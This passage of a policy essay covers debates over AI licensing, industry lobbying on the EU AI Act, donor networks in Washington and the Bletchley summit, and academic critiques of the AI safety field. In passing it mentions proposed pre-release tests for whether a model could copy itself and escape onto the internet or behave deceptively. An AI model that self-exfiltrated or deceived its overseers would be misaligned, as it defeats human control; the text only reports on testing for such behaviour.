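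Some critics changed their minds before such studies appeared. When the experiments were published in 2025, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent sceptic of AI hype, said publicly that he had thought for more than a year that he had been wrong about distraction. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi had measured, from the influence of campaigning coalitions on policy, but did not think distraction had occurred there either. He thought the people worried about safety and the people worried about ethics had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

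The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is that year's best evidence that extinction warnings distract from other harms. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, but thought existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle them.

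## OpenAI's call for licensing and the lobbying over the EU AI Act

Two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to require government licenses for the most capable AI models. Yet OpenAI had spent the previous year asking European officials to keep its products out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act.

### A licence for models that did not yet exist

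Altman testified on 16 May 2023 alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, proposed licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". At the hearing, according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, he proposed a new agency that would issue the licences and could take them away. Before release, each model would have to pass safety tests, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results.

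Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models should need a licence. Altman said that computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to set the threshold by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects to face lighter rules. "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google," he told another senator. He also said that the licence was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time, so by his description it would not have covered anything OpenAI was then selling.

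Marcus warned the senators that regulatory capture could leave them with rules that did little except keep out small companies. He also vouched for Altman's sincerity. Altman said that he held no equity in OpenAI, which weakens the case that he had a personal motive but doesn't rule out a motive for the company. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman replied that few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this had benefits as well as dangers because a small group is easier to watch. Both a regulator and a company that expected to be in that group might agree.

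The hearing doesn't support the distraction hypothesis. Senators spent most of it on elections, jobs, privacy, copyright and children, and near the end Altman called that emphasis appropriate. Montgomery opposed licensing the technology and wanted rules for particular uses, with the strictest for the riskiest. She warned that debating a new agency, which Congress did not go on to create, could delay holding companies responsible for harm they were already causing.

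### What OpenAI had asked for in Brussels

In June 2023 TIME published documents it had obtained from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules. They cover meetings and correspondence from June 2022 to March 2023, so most predate ChatGPT and all predate Altman's testimony. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a seven-page paper, sent to officials in September 2022, in which OpenAI made several requests.

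- The Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" by default. That label brought duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight, which the EU has since postponed.
- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have put systems in that category if their text or images could pass for human work.
- Companies should be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.
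- Some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, should escape the high-risk label.

The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks, a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. Legislators also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, and the documents do not show whose arguments persuaded the legislators. OpenAI said that policymakers had requested its comments and that it supported the EU's goals.

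Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said that it had no plans to leave. This makes it less likely that he had simply changed his mind between September 2022 and May 2023, as many people did after ChatGPT. OpenAI could consistently accept strict control of powerful models it might build later while resisting strict duties on the products already earning it money, and this combination suited the company. This is the best evidence for the critics' claim that companies would rather discuss regulating future systems than present ones. It does not show that Altman's fears were insincere, since someone can fear a future system and still think that software for drafting exam questions needs little supervision.

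### Mistral and the three governments

Other companies got what they wanted from the same law by arguing that the danger was small. Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023, had 22 employees and no popular product to defend. Its chief lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Aleph Alpha's papers argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI models, not the models themselves.

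France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in November. Euractiv (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct for foundation models that would initially carry no sanctions. Their paper, quoted by TechInformed, placed the risks "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that France and Germany feared for home-grown companies such as Mistral. It added that the Parliament's negotiators had reportedly ended a meeting early over the demand. Fortune (2023) reported that Aleph Alpha's backers included SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's largest companies.

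As a minister in 2022, O had called for more regulation, even if that meant Europe's rules would differ from America's. But in 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies said that the Act would endanger the continent's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that his Mistral shares earned him €23 million. Investors had many reasons to value Mistral, so nobody can say how much of that sum was due to lighter rules. Still, he had at least as direct a financial interest in reassuring people about AI as any American executive had in alarming them.

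In the final deal of December 2023, negotiators dropped most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed for general-purpose models, including checks on fundamental rights. They kept transparency rules for all such models and added heavier duties for those above a threshold of computing power. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 exceeded it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's head, called the result "perfectly manageable". The threshold resembled the one Altman had proposed to the Senate, but it benefited European companies and left OpenAI with the heavier duties. People who had dismissed the warnings won an exemption from rules that would also have protected the public from discrimination.

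In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Some participants in the negotiations had noticed that the American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making their case. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. Their suspicion was reasonable given the timing, but the timing alone does not prove it.

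### How companies influence policy

The lobbying over the EU AI Act is closer to what American policy experts fear than Altman's licensing proposal is. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. An emphasis on extinction could be an example of the third outcome, but a burdensome licence would be the opposite of the first two.

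The researchers also recorded which channels of influence came up in the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15, and advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13. Academic capture, where companies influence research through funding, jobs or access, came up in ten, and control over the information that reaches policymakers came up in nine. Officials' deference to high-status people and media capture each came up in seven.

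These figures measure how often experts thought of a channel, not how much it changed policy, and seventeen people are too few to represent the field. Still, most of the channels work without a formal request for a rule. For example, an executive can set the agenda by getting officials to spend a year discussing future superintelligence or competition with America.

### What a licence costs a large firm and a small one

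Suppose a large firm has 10 million subscribers and a small firm has 1 million. Each subscriber brings in $20 a year after running costs, so the large firm makes $200 million a year and the small one makes $20 million. The government then requires a licence that costs $30 million a year, whatever the size of the firm. The licence costs the large firm $3 per subscriber and the small firm $30. The small firm would now lose $10 million a year, so it closes.

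| Situation | Large firm's yearly profit | Small firm's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | $200 million | $20 million |
| Both need a licence; the small firm closes and its subscribers move | $190 million | none |
| The same, and the large firm adds $2 to its yearly price | $212 million | none |
| Only the large firm needs a licence | $170 million | $20 million |

In the second row, the large firm has lost its only competitor and taken all its customers, yet it is worse off than before. The same would happen with any licence fee high enough to drive out the small firm, if subscribers are equally profitable to both firms. Such a fee must exceed the small firm's entire profit, which is the most the large firm can gain by taking over its subscribers. With a single small rival, the large firm therefore needs to raise its price as well. Here, an increase of 91 cents a year is enough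 if nobody cancels. With ten small rivals of the same size, it would gain without raising its price, because their subscribers would bring in $200 million and the licence would cost $30 million.

Exempting firms with fewer than 1.2 million subscribers would change the result, because the small firm would carry on and the large one would simply lose $30 million. An incumbent that asks for this exemption is either acting against its immediate interest or expecting to gain in some other way.

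An incumbent could gain from the threshold itself, because it can stop a small firm from growing. Just below the threshold, the small firm would earn almost $24 million. Once it crossed, it would have to pay for the licence and would need 2.7 million subscribers to earn that much again. A licence might also reassure cautious customers or persuade legislators not to pass stricter rules. The incumbent gains most if some of its large rivals cannot meet the conditions however much they spend.

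Altman's proposal belongs in the last row of the table because it exempted start-ups. What he told the Senate therefore doesn't support the accusation that he wanted to crush them with paperwork. Google would have faced the same costs as OpenAI, so neither would have gained an advantage over the other. Licensing could still disadvantage a large developer that publishes its model's weights, because once the public has downloaded the model, the developer cannot comply with a requirement to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model.

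### The case for open weights

In October 2023, Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and were encouraging fear of extinction to get rules that would damage it. He thought that the idea that AI could kill everyone and the idea that licensing would make it safe were both bad, and that together they would crush innovation.

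Ng's positive case depends on a distinction between a technology and its applications. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He would therefore regulate medical devices and weapons but not motors, and likewise AI applications but not the underlying models. Open weights let a new company build a product without a dominant supplier's permission, and let outside researchers examine a model. Ng's investment fund stands to gain from this, but so do people who are not investors.

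The motor comparison leaves out a difference between closed and open-weight models. A closed developer can watch for criminal uses and cut off the customer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot do this, and that a malicious user can frequently remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power. Ball thought the benefits of the best open models probably still outweighed the additional risks in 2025, but that this could change with later models.

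Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use the term "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open weights. Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to make these limits ever more intrusive to keep them effective. The limits would also leave a few companies in control. If thousands of products depend on the same two or three models, one flaw or one irresponsible owner can affect them all.

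Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers, help defenders use AI to find weaknesses in software, support institutions such as a free press, and require companies to report incidents. These measures do not depend on predicting which danger will arrive, and many would also reduce present harms.

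Building resilience takes time, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be enough because they think AI will spread through the economy over decades. AI's progress since they wrote makes that assumption less safe. Some harms are also hard to recover from. A bank can repair its systems after a cyberattack, but better public institutions are a poor remedy for an engineered pandemic that has already begun. These objections don't undermine their point about concentration, because a licensing system could be necessary and still give a few companies too much power.

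Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, opposes licensing for a narrower reason. Chatbots compete with one another and with newspapers, search engines and other sources, which gives people ways to discover errors and bias. Zhang would rely on this competition, supported by audits and transparency rules, to deal with misinformation and hateful content, and would keep firmer regulation for problems the market handles badly, such as privacy and copyright. This is a reasonable argument against licensing a chatbot for what it says, but it doesn't apply to a model that helps someone make a weapon, one of Altman's two examples.

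### The case for approval before release

Supporters of licensing usually point to medicines. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The drug contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, compares AI companies to drug makers before the disaster, because for both, any testing before release was voluntary.

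The plan is modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and on experiments to check each one. The company could release the model only after it passed, and would still have some duties afterwards. The main advantage is that the company, which knows the most about the model, would have to produce evidence that the public could not get for itself. The regulator could also rely on test results instead of an executive's word.

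The proposal lists large difficulties with its own approach. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete set of requirements or design reliable tests for all of them. A company might use an unapproved model internally. Computing power may also be a poor way to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Ball adds that a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, because today's most advanced model soon becomes ordinary. In the example above, the small firm would lose its exemption without gaining any subscribers. Ball would regulate companies instead of models. They could choose among competing private certifiers, and certification would protect them from some lawsuits over misuse by customers.

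Drug approval favours established manufacturers, but safety pressure can instead help newcomers. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, model a market with one established company and one newcomer. Each has a stock of training data and decides how much of it to use for performance and how much for safety. The established company has to meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely, and this lowers its product's performance. The newcomer can then match that performance with less data. In one part of the model, when the established company's data grows 16-fold, the amount the newcomer needs grows only eightfold.

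The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two standards converge. With settings based on real language models, halving the difference multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, or by about 15 when the standards are already close. A threshold can therefore help new companies, while a uniform licence would remove that advantage. But the model doesn't include a licence fee, and the newcomer benefits because it can be less safe, which is a problem if a small company can build a dangerous system.

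In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a different model to test the view, shared by Ng, IBM and the three European governments, that rules should apply to uses of AI. One firm builds a general-purpose AI model, and a second, specialist firm adapts it, for instance for hospitals. Both can make the product safer. In the simplest version, safer products earn more, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

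Suppose each firm's income equals the product's final level of safety. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5 units of safety, because any further improvement costs more than it earns. The other rows show what happens when the regulator sets a minimum.

| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
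| Developer must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The minimum of 0.9 makes the product less safe than having no rule. The developer knows the specialist must reach 0.9 anyway, so it spends nothing on safety, and the specialist does all the work for almost no profit. When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both, safety and both profits rise because neither can leave the work to the other.

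The result depends on customers paying for safety, which they may not do when the victims are strangers. It also applies to weak rules, and a minimum well above 1.0 for the specialist would not lower safety in this way. But the result reverses the usual suspicion about who benefits. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google argued in Brussels against putting the strictest duties on general-purpose models. In this economic model, a weak rule on uses alone favours the large developer and harms the smaller companies that depend on it.

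### A testing body paid for by the companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan for testing the most advanced models before release. About a month earlier, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 had shown that the American government could switch off a leading model overnight. Hassabis based the proposed testing body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the new body, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, passing them would become a condition of sale in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

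Altman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. By 15 September, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the proposed name. The government's role was still unsettled in late October, when *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a task force under Jay Clayton that was working out Washington's relations with the developers.

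The exemption for start-ups means that the large companies would bear the direct cost, as under Altman's 2023 proposal, but they could gain in other ways. Hassabis told Axios that having a model tested would bring a company prestige. His rules would also cover open and closed models from every country, although he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu take part. If those developers refused and the United States enforced the rules, American companies would lose competitors whose freely available models limit what they can charge. Without enforcement, American companies would pay for tests that their rivals avoided.

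Hassabis proposed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. A model that discriminated against job applicants could pass all of them. Other laws would therefore have to deal with most present harms, even if the tests are worth having.

People who want stronger public control think the companies would have too much influence over their own examiner. In May, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* to an earlier idea for a review group that officials and executives would design together. She pointed out that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also argues that letting the industry supervise itself is not enough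 to serve the public interest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the effectiveness of such a body depends on design choices that were still open in July.

Opponents of licensing have the opposite complaint, that Hassabis's plan is the 2023 proposal under a new name. They are right about its final stage, since a test that a company must pass before it can sell a model is a licence. The voluntary stage makes the introduction more gradual, but the plan still leads to licensing. However, Altman wanted a government agency to issue the licences, whereas under Hassabis's plan a start-up that outgrew its exemption would need approval from a body that its largest competitors fund.

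## Donors, policy fellows and the Bletchley summit

In April 2023, a month before Altman asked the Senate to require licences, Jeff Alstott of RAND, an influential American think tank, emailed a licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups that the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar had set up. He claimed to have shown it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. That month RAND also received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on extinction risk, to study the risks of advanced AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported both the email and the grant.

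Open Philanthropy gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism and also pays for work on global health, farm animals and pandemics. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

### Grants and fellows in Washington

Politico's reporting and the donor's own records give the size of the main grants.

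| Recipient | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $97 million | 2019 and 2021 |
| OpenAI, then a non-profit | $30 million | 2017 |
| RAND, for AI and biosecurity | $15.5 million | April and May 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| First group of technology policy fellows | $2.9 million | January 2022 |

The smallest of these grants attracted the most criticism. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or a federal agency. Open Philanthropy's grant record lists the 15 fellows of 2022 and their hosts. Five went to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate subcommittee, the Pentagon, the health department and the cybersecurity agency. The other ten went to think tanks and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties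 online.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to create, then took over the programme. By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for all three senators whom Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had chosen to lead on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing scheme with Josh Hawley, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest.

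Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, and did not direct anyone to a particular office. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. But its own document, last updated in August 2022, said the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, while also welcoming other views. A programme that advertises for people interested in catastrophic risks will attract them even if it does not screen applicants. Some of the jobs were also more routine than the headlines implied. Senator Todd Young's fellow did little work on AI, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the law that subsidises American chip factories.

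Lazzaro (2023), summarising the findings for Fortune, called Open Philanthropy's influence covert. The word fits Alstott's email but not the fellowship, which Open Philanthropy advertised on its website. Defenders of the programme are right that Open Philanthropy states its aims openly. The later funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists about $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of it. Another $17.4 million, or 58 per cent, came through three large charities that mostly pass on money for other donors. The filings need not name those donors, so they don't show who supplied most of Horizon's money.

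The donors also had ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Altman had led an investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts paid by Open Philanthropy would help bring in licensing rules that only a few companies could meet. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups. That is true if the law exempts small developers, as Altman's proposal did. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work. This weakens the suspicion of greed, but a more valuable Anthropic would still mean more money for the causes he favours.

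Anthropic's position on licensing weakens the claim that the network was lobbying on its behalf. A researcher at one of the donor's grantees was promoting licensing to Congress, but Anthropic, the company closest to the donor, rejected it. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

A shared funder also does not prove that the funder gave instructions. RAND said that its rules prevent donors from influencing its conclusions. Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, were both well known in effective altruism, so Open Philanthropy probably paid for views they already held. That is still a form of influence, because a donor can choose which views to pay people to work on full-time without asking anyone to change their mind, and Congress has few experts of its own to disagree. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer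 scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought this mattered because Congress would give AI its attention only once. Congress did not pass the licensing scheme.

### Who went to Bletchley

Effective altruists had more success in London. Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with the movement "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it gave no details. The appointments made in 2023 are public. Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. Hogarth had just warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". He had shares in Anthropic and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build such models. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but also a prominent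 doctor and the director of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. Matt Clifford, who ran a company that backs start-up founders, and the former diplomat Jonathan Black prepared the summit.

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The British government's list of participants included the main American developers, Open Philanthropy, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. It also included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which all work on present harms. These critics had little say over the agenda, which was weighted towards loss of control and misuse.

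Two days earlier, more than 100 organisations and individuals had sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public control over data, coordinated the letter. The signatories objected that the closed event marginalised the people most affected by AI, while the companies that built the systems were helping to shape the rules. They said AI was already being used to dismiss people by algorithm and profile them for loans by their postcode. They also said that small businesses and artists were losing out as a few large firms gained power. Much of this complaint concerned who took part in the summit, and it would still apply even if every warning about frontier models were true.

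Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a related argument in London on the day the summit opened. She asked whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm cuts off his health cover. In the same speech she announced the ten American foundations' pledge to fund work on such problems. The summit gave critics who accused it of diverting attention from present harms a prominent occasion to discuss them.

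The European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, as well as to bias, privacy and human rights. The declaration is not binding, and the new institutions proved more durable. Hogarth's taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and the United States announced its own institute. Bengio agreed to lead an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and several developers agreed to let governments test new models before release.

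It is harder to show that Britain gave up anything for this. The government had announced in March 2023, before the extinction statement, that it would pass no new AI law for the time being and would leave bias and other harms to existing regulators. The summit came later, so it can't have caused that choice, though it may have made it easier to defend.

### From safety to opportunity

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept "safety" on its agenda, and 16 companies made voluntary promises about handling severe risks. France dropped the word for its AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where President Macron promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which covered work, energy use and access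 for poorer countries, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and had too little on national security.

Days later Britain renamed its own body the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks related to security, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi had "impact" in its title.

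If extinction talk had been keeping present harms off the agenda, those harms should have received more attention when it receded in 2025. The Paris declaration did give work and the environment more space than Bletchley had. But in the same week the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over damage done by AI, and the British institute said it would not work on bias at about the same time as it dropped the word "safety". Most of the attention went to investment and national security. This is only a rough test, because Donald Trump's return to office and competition with China changed so much at once, but the result counts against the distraction hypothesis.

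The British institute has survived the political changes since its founding. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, it is exempt from civil-service pay limits so that it can recruit leading researchers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, lists it alongside Coefficient Giving as a source of grants for outside researchers. Taxpayers therefore now fund some of the work that private donors once funded almost alone.

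### How a small field came to be believed

Academic critics have tried to explain this influence without assuming a plot. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods for deciding what counts as knowledge. They studied how this community forms through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

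They illustrate the process with an imaginary student. She joins a university group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI and the future. She takes a job building language models, and in the evenings she reads safety papers that group members post on the same forums. One community has now shaped her moral priorities, her career and her idea of good evidence. As people like her move into companies, universities and policy organisations, officials seeking several independent opinions may end up consulting one circle of acquaintances.

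Donors made this circle grow faster. Ahmed and colleagues point to the Future Fund, which paid for organisations, research and media in 2022. Its backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. The fund collapsed with his exchange that year, but the community continued. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses their study to warn against monoculture and heavy reliance on reputation. It proposes that researchers publish their data and methods and report attempts to find flaws in their own results, so that outsiders can check a claim without knowing who made it.

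Ahmed and colleagues did not study parallel communities in depth, so their study explains how the AI safety field stays cohesive but cannot show that it is unusually closed. Economists, climate scientists and the AI ethics researchers who criticise the safety field also train together, cite one another and advise governments. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, safety researchers escaped academic baggage by working outside universities but perhaps lost some academic strengths.

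How the field defines itself also affects who counts as an expert. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that people often define AI safety as exclusively or mainly about catastrophes from future systems, which would leave out an engineer who prevents accidents with today's medical software. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but the field's founding technical agenda covers more ordinary problems that a hospital would also want solved, such as harmful side effects, systems that earn a high score without doing the job, and failure under unfamiliar conditions.

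### Eugenics and the seven ideologies

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much harsher argument about where the ideas come from. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their 2024 paper as an answer to the question of why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence at all. The acronym covers seven movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to improve human beings by technology;
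- extropianism, an optimistic Californian version of it from the 1980s and 1990s;
- singularitarianism, which expects machine intelligence to run away from ours;
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading through space and merging with machines;
- rationalism, an internet community devoted to better reasoning;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

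Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and donors and descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They think the movements have kept the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that hopes of an AI utopia and fears of an AI apocalypse come from the same source. They also argue that nobody can test a system for safety if it is supposed to do everything, so companies should build systems with defined tasks.

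The engineering argument is stronger without the genealogy. A reader who has never heard of Huxley can see why a general system is harder to test than a program that reads X-rays. The history may explain why certain people found the goal attractive, but an idea with disreputable origins can still be true. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It is a poor guide to people's policy views, because some of those it covers want to halt the training of powerful models and others want to speed it up.

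### Whose future, and who decides

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a more careful case from inside the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre that Huw Price co-founded. They accept the study of extinction but criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach to it, which combines transhumanism, longtermism and the view that the best future is the one with the greatest total well-being.

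Cremer and Kemp begin with the definition of existential risk. Once it includes the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, someone has to decide what that potential is. On Bostrom's account, a civilisation that never reaches technological maturity has suffered an existential catastrophe, even if its people live contentedly for a million years. Most of humanity has never endorsed that judgement. Cremer and Kemp then argue that it can lead to dangerous advice. If the future at stake is almost infinitely valuable, extreme measures such as worldwide surveillance may seem justified, and those measures bring risks of their own.

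They recommend that researchers study what could kill everyone separately from the question of which future would be best, recruit people with other values, and let citizens deliberate about how much risk to accept. These remedies are practical, and of all the academic critiques, this one gives governments the clearest thing to do. Its objection that a few philosophers have no mandate to define humanity's future also applies to the companies that decide to build systems that might end it.

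Cremer and Kemp reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, for fear that donors would withdraw funding. Outsiders can't check this account, but if it is right, fear of losing funding can discourage criticism in a small field with a few large donors, even when the donors do nothing.

### Calo on status

In Undark, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who specialises in AI, asked why the people who build and profit from AI were leading the call to worry about extinction. He knew many signatories of the 2023 statement and thought most of them were sincere. But he argued that warning of a hypothetical danger demands less of a company than addressing bias, surveillance and environmental damage, which takes staff and money. He predicted that efforts to "mitigate the risk of extinction" would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic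 laboratories.

He then turned to status, arguing that saying a technology could end humanity implies that the people who understand it are doing the most important work in the world, so they gain standing as well as customers. The extinction statement illustrates this, since hundreds of its signatories identified themselves as "AI scientists". Unlike money, status explains why professors with nothing to sell might enjoy sounding the alarm.

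Calo also wrote that attention is limited, and that the statement's signatories conceded this by asking for extinction risk to be a "priority". That is a good reply to those who say we can worry about everything. But his conclusion depends on his belief that the risk is low, since prioritizing extinction risk is a mistake only if the danger does not deserve it. He believed this because he saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word or pixel to a system that could escape control, a view that progress in AI has made harder to hold. His forecast of gestures that demand little of developers did fit Bletchley's voluntary promises. It fits less well with the European duties for the largest models, which require more of developers than holding a workshop.

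### Eighty-one papers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined what the academic literature on existential risk from AI takes for granted. In September 2024 they searched two large research databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers in English that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". They found 233 results and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and screening the rest. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and which social and material conditions it discussed.

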